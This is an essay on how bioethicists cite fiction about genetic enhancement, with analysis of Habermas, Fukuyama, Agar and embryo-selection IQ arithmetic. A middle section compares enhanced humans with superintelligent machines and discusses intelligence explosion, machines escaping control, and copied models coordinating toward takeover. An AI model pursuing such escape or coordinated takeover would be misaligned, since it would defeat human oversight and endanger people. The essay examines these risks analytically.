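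In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defends enhancement and replies that the World State in *Brave New World* does the opposite by stunting people. Kass could answer that people buy Prozac and MTV for themselves, so comfort might weaken them without any World State. Researchers could look for this effect in data on drugs and entertainment. But if comfort did weaken people this way, it would make them placid, and so not much of a threat to anyone.

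### Habermas on the designed child

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes an argument against designing children that doesn't depend on fiction. He holds that people can be free and equal only if they can each see themselves as the author of their own life. Children can argue with their upbringing and reject it when they grow up, but they can't argue with an intention that their parents built into their genes. A designed child may therefore see her parents as co-authors of her life, and she can never be their equal in this respect, because they designed her and she can't design them. Habermas concludes that parents should alter their children's genes only to prevent serious disease, where they can presume that the child would agree.

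Bostrom replies that nobody chooses her own genes, so a child who gets hers by chance has no more control over them than one whose parents selected them. He argues that good health and a wide range of talents would give a child more options than they took away. He notes that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. He also imagines a case in which playing Mozart to pregnant women makes their children more musical. He says nobody would want to ban this just because a violinist might one day discover that her parents had "programmed" her.

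The Mozart example is better than the test-tube babies because it involves what Habermas objects to, a deliberate influence that comes before birth and can't be undone. The parents of test-tube babies wanted a child but did not specify what kind. Bostrom also partly misses the point when he counts the child's options, because Habermas cares about who did the choosing. Parents who have paid for musical genes may expect the child to become a musician, whereas nobody has a plan behind genes that come by chance. But many parents already have such expectations and make their children take violin lessons for years.

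Habermas writes only that we "cannot rule out" that knowing about the design would restrict the child's choices. Whether it would depends on what she believes about genes. A designed child who knew, as Irene learns in *Gattaca*, how little her genes had determined would have less reason to think of her parents as co-authors of her life. The argument also isn't specific to superhuman ability, since it would apply equally to a child whose parents chose her eye colour.

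### Fukuyama on a shared human nature

Fukuyama, an American political scientist, opens *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) with *Brave New World* and says he aims to show that Huxley was right. His main argument does not depend on the novel. Fukuyama thinks people are entitled to equal rights, though they differ in intelligence, strength and wealth, among other things, because they all share an essential human quality, which he calls "Factor X". If biotechnology changed that quality in some people but not others, equal rights would lose their basis and the enhanced could claim greater rights than everyone else.

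Probably the best answer comes from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, which Agar (2012) quotes and disputes in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. For Buchanan, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable, and answer to them. Everyone above this threshold has the same moral status, however far above it they are. People already vary a great deal in how well they reason, and a brilliant judge has no more right to life than a muddled one. By the same rule, superhumans would be unusually able persons with the same moral status as everyone else.

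Fukuyama seems to fear that if societies admit new kinds of being, some humans will lose moral status to make room for them. Bostrom also replies that Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no sign that the supply of moral status is fixed. The precedent isn't quite the right one, since those groups were asking to join as equals, while Fukuyama's superhumans would be asking for more than equality and might have the means to get it. Aristocracy is a closer comparison. European aristocrats claimed an inherited superiority for centuries even though they shared a human nature with their servants. That shared nature did not protect equality by itself, and enough people had to insist on laws that did.

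Defenders of enhancement also argue from imagined worlds. Bostrom wants people to create "more uplifting and appealing visions" of what they might become. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that he ends a defence of enhancement with a "leap into an imaginary future posthuman world" and never confronts the warnings against such a world from Kolnai, a philosopher of dignity. The complaint is fair, because an invented pleasant posthuman society is no better as evidence than Huxley's unpleasant one.

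### Annas, Andrews and Isasi on war between two species

The most alarming prediction comes from Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*. They propose a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, that would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberate heritable changes. They think one reason for the treaty has received too little attention, and it goes roughly like this.

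1. Cloning will lead to attempts to make "better" children.
2. If the attempts succeed, a new species or subspecies of humans will emerge.
3. Its members will probably regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter.
4. Ordinary people may see this coming and strike first.
5. Because genocide is a predictable danger, experiments that alter the species are potential weapons of mass destruction, and the world should ban them by treaty.

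The second step rests on a story more directly than anything in Kass or Fukuyama does. Annas and colleagues take it from "the scenario envisioned by Silver and others such as Nancy Kress". Lee Silver, the geneticist who objected to *Gattaca*, had forecast in his book that parents competing to give their children an advantage would eventually split humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Kress's *Beggars* novels fit the fourth step better than the third because the enhanced are the victims.

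Bostrom thinks enhanced and unenhanced people are unlikely to become separate species. Different parents would make different changes to their children and many would make none, so the two groups' abilities would overlap. He is surely right, at least for the first several generations. Two groups also have to stop having children together to become separate species, and neither Silver, in his account of the market, nor Annas, in his proposal for a treaty, explains why they would.

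His reply on violence is weaker. He says the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up and kill the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't, because a well-organised society can hold together even when many groups within it could gang up on the rest. Height is too easy a case, since hardly anyone feels loyal to people of the same height. Killers in real genocides have picked out their victims by religion, ethnicity or class. But they had much the same abilities as their victims, which suggests that a biological gap isn't the cause. The organisers had to persuade enough people that some group was a threat to them. Enhancement might give organisers a new group to portray that way, and a famous article that describes children not yet conceived as a future enemy species might help them do it.

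Annas and colleagues also make arguments that don't rely on fiction. They dismiss the hope that everyone would get the same genetic improvements as "pie in the sky", because fewer than ten per cent of the world's people had access to contemporary medicine and more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance. Those are good reasons to expect unequal access, but they are far from showing that it would lead to slaughter. They also say that the danger to the children would justify the treaty by itself, because genes interact in unpredictable ways and the first attempts would be experiments on people who could not consent. A reader can accept this argument without accepting the prediction of a war between species.

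### Agar on sacrifice without abuse

Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, argues that ordinary people would lose even if superhumans treated everyone exactly as morality requires. He sets aside the scenario in which superior beings victimise humans, which he describes as frequent in science fiction. He argues first that some enhanced beings, whom he calls "post-persons", could have a higher moral status than persons, and then that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

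Buchanan's threshold seems to rule out post-persons. Agar answers with the example of a Spanish school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. A student who knows slightly more Spanish than an intermediate classmate stays in the intermediate class, but one who knows much more moves up. Personhood could work like the intermediate class. All existing persons belong in it, which explains why they are equals, and a being far beyond the human range might belong in the class above.

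Buchanan also objects that nobody can say what the higher status would consist in. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if the status depends on a superior way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it and would already qualify. He argues instead by induction from known cases. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. The capacity for practical reasoning has no upper limit, and since there are three levels within the known range, he thinks it unlikely that there are none beyond it. He compares this inference to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which extrapolates from only one inhabited planet.

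The danger is that a higher moral status might permit post-persons to sacrifice ordinary humans for their own benefit. Agar agrees with the philosopher Jeff McMahan that killing a few persons can be right in a supreme emergency, when it prevents a very large number of deaths, but not merely to gain a benefit, however great. People do allow this with animals, for instance in lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys that may lead to treatments for human diseases. If persons are safe from such treatment only because nothing ranks above them, the arrival of post-persons would end their protection. Post-persons might then be justified in using ordinary humans as laboratory subjects, and humans would be ideal subjects because the two are closely related. Humans could not count on sharing the cures, since no hospital puts a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. Their only valid complaint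 would be against the people who had created post-persons without any duty to do so.

Agar describes an alternative explanation that would defeat this argument. Persons may be protected because they can reason about what to do, and they would keep that ability if superhuman people appeared. He prefers the explanation based on rank because it fits how people treat other lower beings, feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting on monkeys. But a person can hold the experimenter accountable and a monkey can't, which is the difference Buchanan thinks important. Many people also believe that the experiments on monkeys are wrong. If they are, the pattern is one of powerful beings exploiting weaker ones, as in the science fiction scenario.

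Agar's induction is also weak. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can reason, so each level of moral status adds a new kind of capacity. His post-persons would have more of a capacity that persons already have. He can say that enough of it would amount to a new kind, but by his own account no human could describe what that would be. His argument therefore doesn't depend on any story, and it would apply equally to machines, since it doesn't depend on what a post-person is made of.

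### From superhuman people to superhuman machines

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom made one exception to his optimism, for a being so capable that it, or a small group like it, could take over the planet. He didn't expect genetic enhancement to produce one soon, but he thought superintelligent machines might raise the problem within a few decades. He argued that the makers of such a being would be obliged to ensure it had humane inclinations, and should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative.

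The argument that machines could become so capable is forty years older. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

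Good's reasoning doesn't rely on a story, but it assumes that each machine will be clever enough to make a substantially better one, which is doubtful. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the designers have to wait for experiments and new factories, progress could slow down.

In principle the same loop exists for people, because superhuman geneticists could find better ways to enhance the next generation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists biological enhancement among the routes to superintelligence, along with AI, the simulation of a whole brain on a computer, and brain implants. In the same year he and Carl Shulman estimated how much embryo selection might add to IQ. They assumed that a future test could predict differences among one couple's embryos, and that these predictions would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best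 of ten embryos would then be expected to exceed the average by about 1.54 standard deviations, or 11.5 points. The best of a hundred would exceed it by about 2.51, or 18.8 points, so ten times as many embryos would add only about seven points. Present tests predict far less than Bostrom and Shulman assumed.

Large gains would require selection over several generations. Bostrom describes a shortcut in which a laboratory selects the best embryos, makes eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combines these into new embryos and repeats the cycle, without any births in between. No laboratory can yet do this with human cells. Bostrom concludes that biology could probably produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, but that machines could eventually become much more intelligent.

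### Raising human intelligence instead of building superintelligence

Some of the people who most fear superintelligent AI would prefer the slower route of enhancing humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. They suggest that humanity could use the time to make people smarter, so that they could work better on controlling AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute, surveyed possible methods in 2024 and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes germline engineering. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 article on the forum LessWrong, makes the technical case for changing many genes in an embryo at once.

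A child conceived in 2026 will turn twenty in 2046 or 2047, so the plan can help only if no one builds a dangerous superintelligence before then. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, which is why they want the halt first. The halt would then provide most of the safety for the first two decades, and anyone who thinks it unachievable has little reason to be interested in the rest of the plan.

Smarter people might also build superintelligence sooner. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that greater human intelligence would probably speed up technology in general, including AI. He thought it might help even more with controlling AI, because that problem requires foresight and leaves little room for trial and error. This is plausible, but it assumes that enhanced people would choose to work on safety. Many clever people already work on making AI more powerful, even though they know the arguments against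 it.

Greely, the Stanford law professor, was raising a concern about fairness, not probability, when he told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that a genetic upper caste ruling over everyone else would make a great plot for science fiction. A better objection comes from combining Habermas with the New Atlantis essay on *Frankenstein*. Parents who want a musician at least want something for their own child, but a child designed to solve the AI problem would be born with a job to do for people she had never met. The essay quotes the theologian Paul Ramsey, who warned in 1970 that control over human genetics could shift doctors' responsibility from the patient in front of them to "that celebrated non-patient, the human species". Supporters can answer that nobody would force her to take the job, but if she is free to refuse, they can't count on her to solve the problem.

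### What carries over

The case for preferring superhuman people to superhuman machines rests largely on motives. An engineered child would have a human brain and a human childhood, and would probably care about roughly what other people care about. There is no comparable reason to expect this of a machine, whose aims depend on how its developers trained it. But human motives aren't necessarily safe. Bostrom himself lists murder, rape, genocide, cheating, torture and racism among the things human nature is susceptible to. *Star Trek*'s Khan is dangerous because of his ambitions, which are human ones. Societies manage ambitious people with elections, courts and police, which work because no individual is stronger or cleverer than everybody else together. A modestly enhanced person wouldn't change that, but someone far enough beyond the human range might. The available methods would take generations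 to produce such a person.

Engineered people and AI models differ more sharply in how they can be copied. Kass writes that cloning "is not Xeroxing", and that a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would be born a bald, toothless baby who knew nothing. A developer, however, can copy a trained model with everything it has learned, and run as many copies as the available computers allow. Bostrom's best reply to Annas and colleagues was that he expected enhanced people to differ too much ever to form a single camp. Copying undermines that reply when it is applied to machines, because thousands of copies of one model would start out with the same abilities and whatever aims it had. The fear of a coordinated group with superior abilities is therefore more reasonable for machines than for the people Annas and colleagues were writing about.

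Legal standing also makes an engineered human more dangerous than a machine in one respect. She is a person from birth, so nobody may experiment on her, lock her up as a precaution or undo her if she turns out badly. The developers of an AI model may test it to destruction, retrain it or delete it, including before they release it. The machine is safer in this respect only if it has no claim to better treatment. Bostrom wants societies to give moral recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon", and if Agar is right about post-persons, a superintelligent machine might have a stronger claim than its developers. Most of the harms that Kass and Habermas describe have no obvious counterpart in a machine, unless a machine can also be robbed of a life of its own.

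Engineered humans and AI also differ in pace. A human generation lasts about 25 years, whereas the research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that leading AI models had held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a new leading model may be only slightly better than the old one, while a generation of enhancement could in theory bring a larger jump. But they do indicate how long a government has to react. A parliament that spent five years on a law about engineered children would finish before the first of them had left primary school. In the same five years, the lead in AI would change hands about 37 times if each leader lasted seven weeks.

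## How writers on genetic engineering cite fiction, and how well it fits

Scholars who write about altering human genes seldom invent a detailed future. The longest example in *Modular Ontologies for Genetically Modified People and their Bioethical Implications* is the opening five pages of a book by Maxwell Mehlman and Jeffrey Botkin, about a white middle-class couple who feel pressure from their peers. Most scholars refer instead to a story readers already know, usually *Brave New World*, *Frankenstein* or *Gattaca*. This saves explaining, but it works only if writer and reader remember the same story, and if the story resembles the technology in the way that matters.

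### What writers take from *Brave New World*

Writers on genome editing cite *Brave New World* far more than any other novel. A Google Scholar search by So for "brave new" together with "CRISPR" found more than 500 academic articles, but that count includes articles that only borrow the phrase. Gouw's *Introducing the Brave New CRISPR World*, for example, would have been counted for its title alone. The figure therefore measures the popularity of Huxley's title better than that of his novel. A similar search for *Gattaca*, the film these writers cite most, found about a third as many articles.

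Bioethicists refer to the book's setting and hardly ever to its plot, So found. The only scene they bring up repeatedly is the first, in which students tour the Central London Hatchery and Huxley explains how the World State makes people. In his paper, So ranks six themes roughly by how often writers raise them, and his footnotes list the works that raise each one.

| Theme | Works So cites for it |
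|---|---|
| Totalitarian control of life | 11 |
| Mind control | 11 |
| Test-tube babies in place of families | 10 |
| Division of society into castes | 10 |
| Shallow, unearned pleasures | 6 |
| People made willing to do menial jobs | 4 |

The order means little, because the top four are practically tied and So chose examples rather than drawing a sample. A government could bring about most of this without changing anyone's genes, given enough schools, drugs and police. The novel is much less useful on the questions that gene editing does raise. In So's view, the book is hard to connect with treating disease, and Huxley's technicians never run into unexpected side effects. The novel also doesn't help with Habermas's worry about a designed child's sense of herself, because the State conditions its citizens to be happy with who they are.

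Some writers also attribute things to *Brave New World* that aren't in it. Huffington Post's *Diving Into The Ethics Of The Technology Behind Designer Babies* (2015) describes a government that manipulates people's genes to create "a race of superhumans and a race of slaves". Huxley's World State doesn't edit genes. He wrote the book more than ten years before Oswald Avery identified DNA as the carrier of heredity, and his technicians use hormones, chemicals and a shortage of oxygen. They also clone embryos by making them divide into as many as 96 identical twins.

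The novel has no superhumans either, since the State stunts the lower castes instead of improving the upper ones. Yet the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, presented the novel in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* as a story about producing improved or post-human people. Others, such as the theologian Ted Peters, have used it as an example of parents designing children to suit their whims, but nobody in the novel has parents in the usual sense, and the State decides what kinds of people it needs.

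Such slips change whom readers blame. A reader who thinks that parents, rather than the government, created Huxley's dystopia will want rules for parents instead of limits on governments. But a government that banned parents from choosing embryos and chose them itself would be closer to the World State than any fertility clinic is.

### Huxley's own eugenics

Opponents of genetic engineering often treat Huxley as a prophet; Kass wrote that Huxley "saw it coming". But Huxley belonged to the Eugenic Education Society, as So points out, and in a 1934 essay he predicted that England would become a nation of "half-wits" unless it adopted compulsory sterilisation. More than two decades later he still feared that falling intelligence would lead to dictatorship. He liked the geneticist Hermann Muller's plan to store high-quality sperm, and in his utopian novel *Island* (1962) grateful married couples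 use a bank of sperm from men with high IQs.

According to So, Huxley never meant *Brave New World* as a warning about technologies such as CRISPR. That conclusion is probably right, but Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't prove it. Clayton describes him as always ready to satirise ideas he embraced, so he could have supported eugenics and mocked it in the same decade. An author's opinions also can't settle whether a warning is sound. So's evidence does weaken the appeal to Huxley's authority, because anyone who cites his 1932 novel as foresight needs a reason to ignore his advice of 1934.

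### *Frankenstein* in medical journals

Many medical articles discuss *Frankenstein*, but very few report data. For their paper *Frankenstein; or, the modern Prometheus*, Cambra-Badii, Guardiola and Baños (2021) searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles that connect the novel with ethics, science, education and similar subjects. They found 56, of which two reported empirical results. One studied Israeli high-school students, who associated Victor Frankenstein with the stereotype of the mad scientist, though a few defended his intentions. The other used a diary of a first-year biomedical class in Brazil that read and discussed the novel. Those students mostly reflected on the responsibility of researchers and the effect of their work on society. Neither study could show that reading the novel changes how people later act in a laboratory. Cambra-Badii and colleagues recommend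 the novel for teaching, but they say that researchers still need to measure what students learn from it.

In an earlier review, the same team found that articles on *Frankenstein* dealt mainly with Victor's personality and science, and much less with the creature or the ethics of the research. That focus leaves out the creature's mistreatment. Words such as "Frankenfood" drop the creature altogether and suggest only that somebody has tampered with nature.

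Science fiction authors seem to draw less on *Frankenstein*. For *Science fiction authors' perspectives on human genetic engineering*, Crocker and colleagues (2022) surveyed 78 authors online, 71 of whom had written about genetic engineering. As influences on their view of gene editing, the authors most often named *Gattaca*, *Star Trek*, *The Island of Doctor Moreau* and *Brave New World*, and rarely named *Frankenstein*. The fact that Victor doesn't alter heredity is unlikely to explain this, because Moreau doesn't alter it in Wells's novel either.

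The authors' answers to another question may explain more. When asked which ethical issues fiction should explore, they most often mentioned affordability, new social divisions, consent and unforeseen safety risks, and seldom mentioned religious objections. The usual objection to Victor is that he was "playing God", so authors who don't find that objection interesting have less reason to think of him. This is only a guess. The authors were volunteers, many of whom heard about the questionnaire through writers' forums and social media, and people are not very reliable judges of what has influenced them.

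### He Jiankui and the two novels

Shortly before the world learned that he had created gene-edited babies, He Jiankui and his colleagues published a commentary in *The CRISPR Journal* that argued against comparing gene editing to Huxley's *Brave New World*. The journal later retracted it. In So's view, He Jiankui feared that allusions to the novel would hurt the public reception of his experiment.

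For the experiment, He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He washed the sperm, which clinics already do to prevent infection from the father. The editing was meant to protect the children from HIV later in life by imitating a natural variant of the gene CCR5 that makes people resistant to most strains of the virus. Both twins instead got changes whose effects in people nobody had studied, and by He's own account one girl kept a normal copy of the gene, which would leave her with little protection. *The Brave New World* (Soni, 2021) recounts that a proposal for a moratorium on germline editing followed quickly. In December 2019, when there was already a third edited child, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

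The four-step test starts with what the story and the real case share and where they differ.

| Comparison | Shared features | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* and He's experiment | An ambitious man works largely in secret and makes people who can't consent | The girls look like other children and have parents who wanted them |
| *Brave New World* and embryo screening | Laboratory staff fertilise eggs and grade embryos | Parents choose and pay, and they hope to raise a trait, not stunt it |
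| *Gattaca* and embryo screening | Parents choose an embryo by its predicted traits | The real predictions are much weaker, and few children have been born this way |

People usually infer from *Frankenstein* that a made being will turn on its maker. In the novel, the creature turns on Victor because Victor abandons him and strangers hate him on sight. Neither cause was present in He Jiankui's case, so the inference fails. The twins may face health risks or unwelcome attention, but there is no reason to think they are dangerous.

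The comparison better supports a more modest inference, that secrecy keeps others from objecting in time. Victor works alone and tells nobody, so nobody can stop him or ask who will look after the creature. He Jiankui also hid much of his work, and most of his critics could object only after the twins existed. But he was less isolated than Victor, because several scientists in the United States knew at least something of his plans. Some advised him against them, yet none made the matter public. They had no clear duty to report him and nobody to report him to. The picture of the lone mad scientist misses this problem because it suggests that openness among colleagues would have been enough.

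*Brave New World* fits the experiment worse. Its dystopia depends on a government that controls all reproduction and conditions everyone from birth. He Jiankui was a scientist with private ambitions, and his government imprisoned him. Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl*, a novel on So's list of alternatives, is closer to what could go wrong. Its title character was engineered with tiny pores for the sake of her looks, so she can hardly sweat in a hot climate. One change to her body had two effects, and a change to CCR5 could too. People who naturally lack a working copy of the gene appear more likely to fall seriously ill when they catch West Nile virus.

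Embryo screening resembles what Huxley's Hatchery does, but the companies that sell it have no power to assign anyone to a caste. If parents all wanted the same traits, they might make children more alike without any World State. The cause would be fashion and competition, which Huxley's citizens don't have because the State makes each of them for one position. The novel remains a reasonable warning about governments that take control of reproduction, but the history of compulsory sterilisation is better evidence of that danger because it happened.

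### *Gattaca* and the companies

*Gattaca* matches current practice better, partly because it shows the right technique, embryo selection. As Ogbunugafor and Edge point out, the geneticist in the film shows Vincent's parents four embryos on a screen and tells them that the child will be "simply the best of you". *CRISPR, a Crossroads in Genetic Intervention* says that the film's premise "is rapidly becoming our reality", but gives gene-editing technologies such as CRISPR as the main example.

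The first child whose parents had chosen an embryo by polygenic score was born in 2020. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion piece that uses *Gattaca* as a warning, names four companies that offer such scoring: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about traits including height, eye colour and intelligence. For intelligence, how much of *Gattaca* is possible depends largely on how accurate the polygenic score is.

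### How much parents can gain by choosing

For a trait such as IQ, the expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with one picked at random, is roughly

gain ≈ E(n) × SD × √(R²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. SD is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in the population that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between families, and embryos from the same parents differ only in the other half.

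Suppose a couple has five embryos and the score predicts 5 per cent of the variation in IQ. Half of 0.05 is 0.025, the square root of which is 0.158. Multiplying that by 15 gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points in predicted IQ among the couple's embryos. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.16 gives an expected gain of about 2.8 points.

The assumed 5 per cent is close to what researchers can achieve with published data. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical newsletter article, puts the current figure at 4.9 per cent. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that a 2019 study in *Cell* estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos. Gwern, a writer who favours long cost-benefit calculations, had earlier estimated about 3 points from ten embryos.

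The calculation rests on several assumptions, most of them generous to the companies:

- The score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. For cognitive traits it usually does worse, because part of what it picks up among strangers is the effect of their families and social circumstances.
- All five embryos are viable, and the chosen one leads to a birth. In practice the best-scoring embryo may fail to implant.
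- The parents care only about IQ. If they also select for height or against heart disease, they can expect a smaller gain in each.
- The score works for this family's ancestry and will still work when the child grows up. The best score for height predicts 40 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry but only 10 to 20 per cent among others, according to Ogbunugafor and Edge.

In September 2026 Nucleus claimed much more than 2.8 points, announcing that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, but parents who don't test wouldn't be choosing the lowest. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. The whitepaper also says that the score accounts for about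 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Putting 19 per cent into the formula gives 7.1 and 5.4 points, so the company's arithmetic is consistent.

| Share of variation predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (published data) | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 14% (The Infinitesimal's ceiling) | 4.6 points | 6.1 points | 12.9 points |
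| 19% (Nucleus's claim) | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 15.0 points |

Nucleus's 19 per cent is higher than the 14 per cent that The Infinitesimal gives as the most any score of this kind could predict within families, but the two figures are on different scales. Nucleus tested its score on people who had taken a short reasoning test for the UK Biobank, a large research database. People's results on that test vary from one sitting to the next, with a correlation of only about 0.6, so Nucleus adjusted its figure to show how well the score predicts the underlying ability, not the test result. If the 14 per cent comes from tests about as unreliable, the same adjustment would raise it to about 23 per cent, which is above Nucleus's figure.

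The adjustment is legitimate in principle, since an embryo's genes affect its future ability and not its luck on the day of a test. But it assumes that a few minutes of verbal and numerical questions measure the same thing as a full IQ test, only less precisely. The 19 per cent is also the company's own figure. Herasight, a competitor, warns in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that customers can't easily interpret results unless companies validate their scores properly and are open about their methods.

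Five points is a small difference for one child. According to The Infinitesimal, a person's IQ test result changes by an average of 8 points when they retake the test after 30 days. Nucleus's score also misses many of the reasons siblings differ. If half the variation in IQ lies within families, a score as good as the company claims would pick out the future smartest child from five embryos a little less than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for picking at random. A week before the September launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

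The same small gain can sound impressive in an advertisement. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has talked about offering parents a child with three times the chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a 19 per cent score would roughly triple an average couple's chance of having a child with an IQ above 145, from about 1.4 to about 4.5 in a thousand. More than 99 per cent of such couples would still not have one.

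Disease risks can mislead in a similar way. The Infinitesimal simulated choosing among ten embryos to avoid severe obesity (a body mass index above 40). The number of cases fell by nearly 45 per cent, but the average index fell by only about one point. Many of the people who avoided severe obesity were just below the threshold instead of just above it. For a disease that is either present or absent, such as cancer, crossing a threshold may make a real difference. But *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that breast cancer scores usually differed only modestly between embryos, and nobody knows whether choosing by them would improve a child's health. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

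### Where *Gattaca* exaggerates

The predictions in *Gattaca* are far more precise than any real genetic score could provide. Minutes after Vincent's birth, a member of the medical team reads out his 42 per cent probability of manic depression, 89 per cent probability of attention deficit disorder and life expectancy of 30.2 years. Ogbunugafor and Edge calculated how unusual a baby would have to be to get such numbers. They used current estimates of how common and heritable the conditions are, and assumed a test that reads the common genetic variants perfectly. For manic depression, Vincent would have to be at about the 99.9999th percentile of genetic risk, or one baby in a million. For attention deficit disorder, he would have to be roughly one in 20 billion.

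A test that captured every genetic influence, including rare variants, could make such predictions for less unusual babies, about one in 140 and one in 250. But even complete knowledge of the genes would not make predictions certain. When one identical twin has bipolar disorder, the other has it only about 40 per cent of the time.

The film's geneticist also exaggerates what selection can do. He tells Vincent's parents that they could conceive naturally a thousand times and never get such a result. With a real score, the best of a thousand embryos would be only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the best of a thousand would be about 15 IQ points above average, which is noticeable but not superhuman, and no couple has a thousand embryos. Bostrom and Shulman's larger estimates require a score that predicts half of the variation in IQ.

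Anyone who cites *Gattaca* as evidence that parents will soon be able to determine how their children turn out is therefore repeating the mistake that its characters make. Kirby, Ogbunugafor and Edge, among others, think the film attacks that mistake. Vincent outlives his forecast and beats his genetically selected brother at swimming, while Jerome, whose excellent genes Vincent borrows, is crushed by falling short of what everyone expected of him. The film's portrayal of overconfident geneticists does fit the present. The company Nucleus, for example, advertised in the New York subway with the slogans "Have Your Best Baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic". The second slogan roughly describes heritability, the share of differences in a population that goes with genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much of a child's IQ the customer can choose, and by the company's own account its score predicts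 much less than half of those differences.

### Where *Gattaca* may clarify

Inaccurate genetic predictions can still lead to discrimination. In the film, this happens because institutions trust the predictions, they can get anybody's DNA, and nobody enforces the law against using it. All three conditions exist at least partly in the United States.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information, but the law has large gaps. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and at least one woman has been unable to get life insurance because of a variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The act also doesn't cover schools, lenders or landlords, though some states have their own rules.

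DNA is also hard to keep private. In *Gattaca* the police find an eyelash of Vincent's, and Irene takes what she believes is his hair to a sequencing service on the corner. American police can now identify an unknown person through relatives who have put their DNA on genealogy sites. Ogbunugafor and Edge report that a database with only about 2 per cent of a population contains detectable cousins of most of the rest. This method identifies people but doesn't predict their abilities. Still, an insurer or employer would need a name to connect a sample with an applicant.

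The film is less convincing about who would discriminate. Vincent's employers judge adults by their DNA, although they could test them directly. A company that wants a good navigator learns far more from a navigation exam than from a polygenic score that predicts a fifth of the variation in reasoning ability. Weak predictions are most useful when the outcome is decades away and nobody can measure it yet. Life insurers and selective nursery schools are in this position. American law protects people from genetic discrimination by employers but not by life insurers, who have more use for a polygenic score.

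Embryo selection may expose different people to discrimination than it does in the film. Vincent suffers because his parents didn't choose him from a batch of embryos. At present, though, most babies conceived naturally have no polygenic scores on record, while a child born after embryo screening may have a file of predictions made before her birth. The file might show a raised risk of heart disease, because her parents could choose only among the embryos they had and may have picked her for another trait. If insurers were allowed to ask for such files, the selected children could be the first to lose by it.

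## Cases in which fiction reached political decisions

*Frankenstein* can be credited with the result of a vote only if the person who made the decision knew the story, acted on it, and would probably have acted differently without it. A politician mentioning it before the vote is not enough. The last condition is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun the vote in a world without *Frankenstein*, but historians can examine the person's other reasons and what officials elsewhere did without the story.

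| Case | Met the story | Acted on it | Would have acted differently without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge hearings on recombinant DNA, 1976 | Yes | In speeches | Probably not |
| Reagan and *WarGames*, 1983–84 | Yes | Yes, by ordering an inquiry | Probably, but mainly in timing |
| British vote on hybrid embryos, 2008 | Almost certainly | No, the majority rejected the warning | No sign of it |
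| Talks on "killer robots", from 2013 | Yes | Perhaps, by agreeing to talk | Unknown |
| *AI 2027*, from 2025 | Yes, in at least one case | No known action | No sign of it |

### The Cambridge hearings

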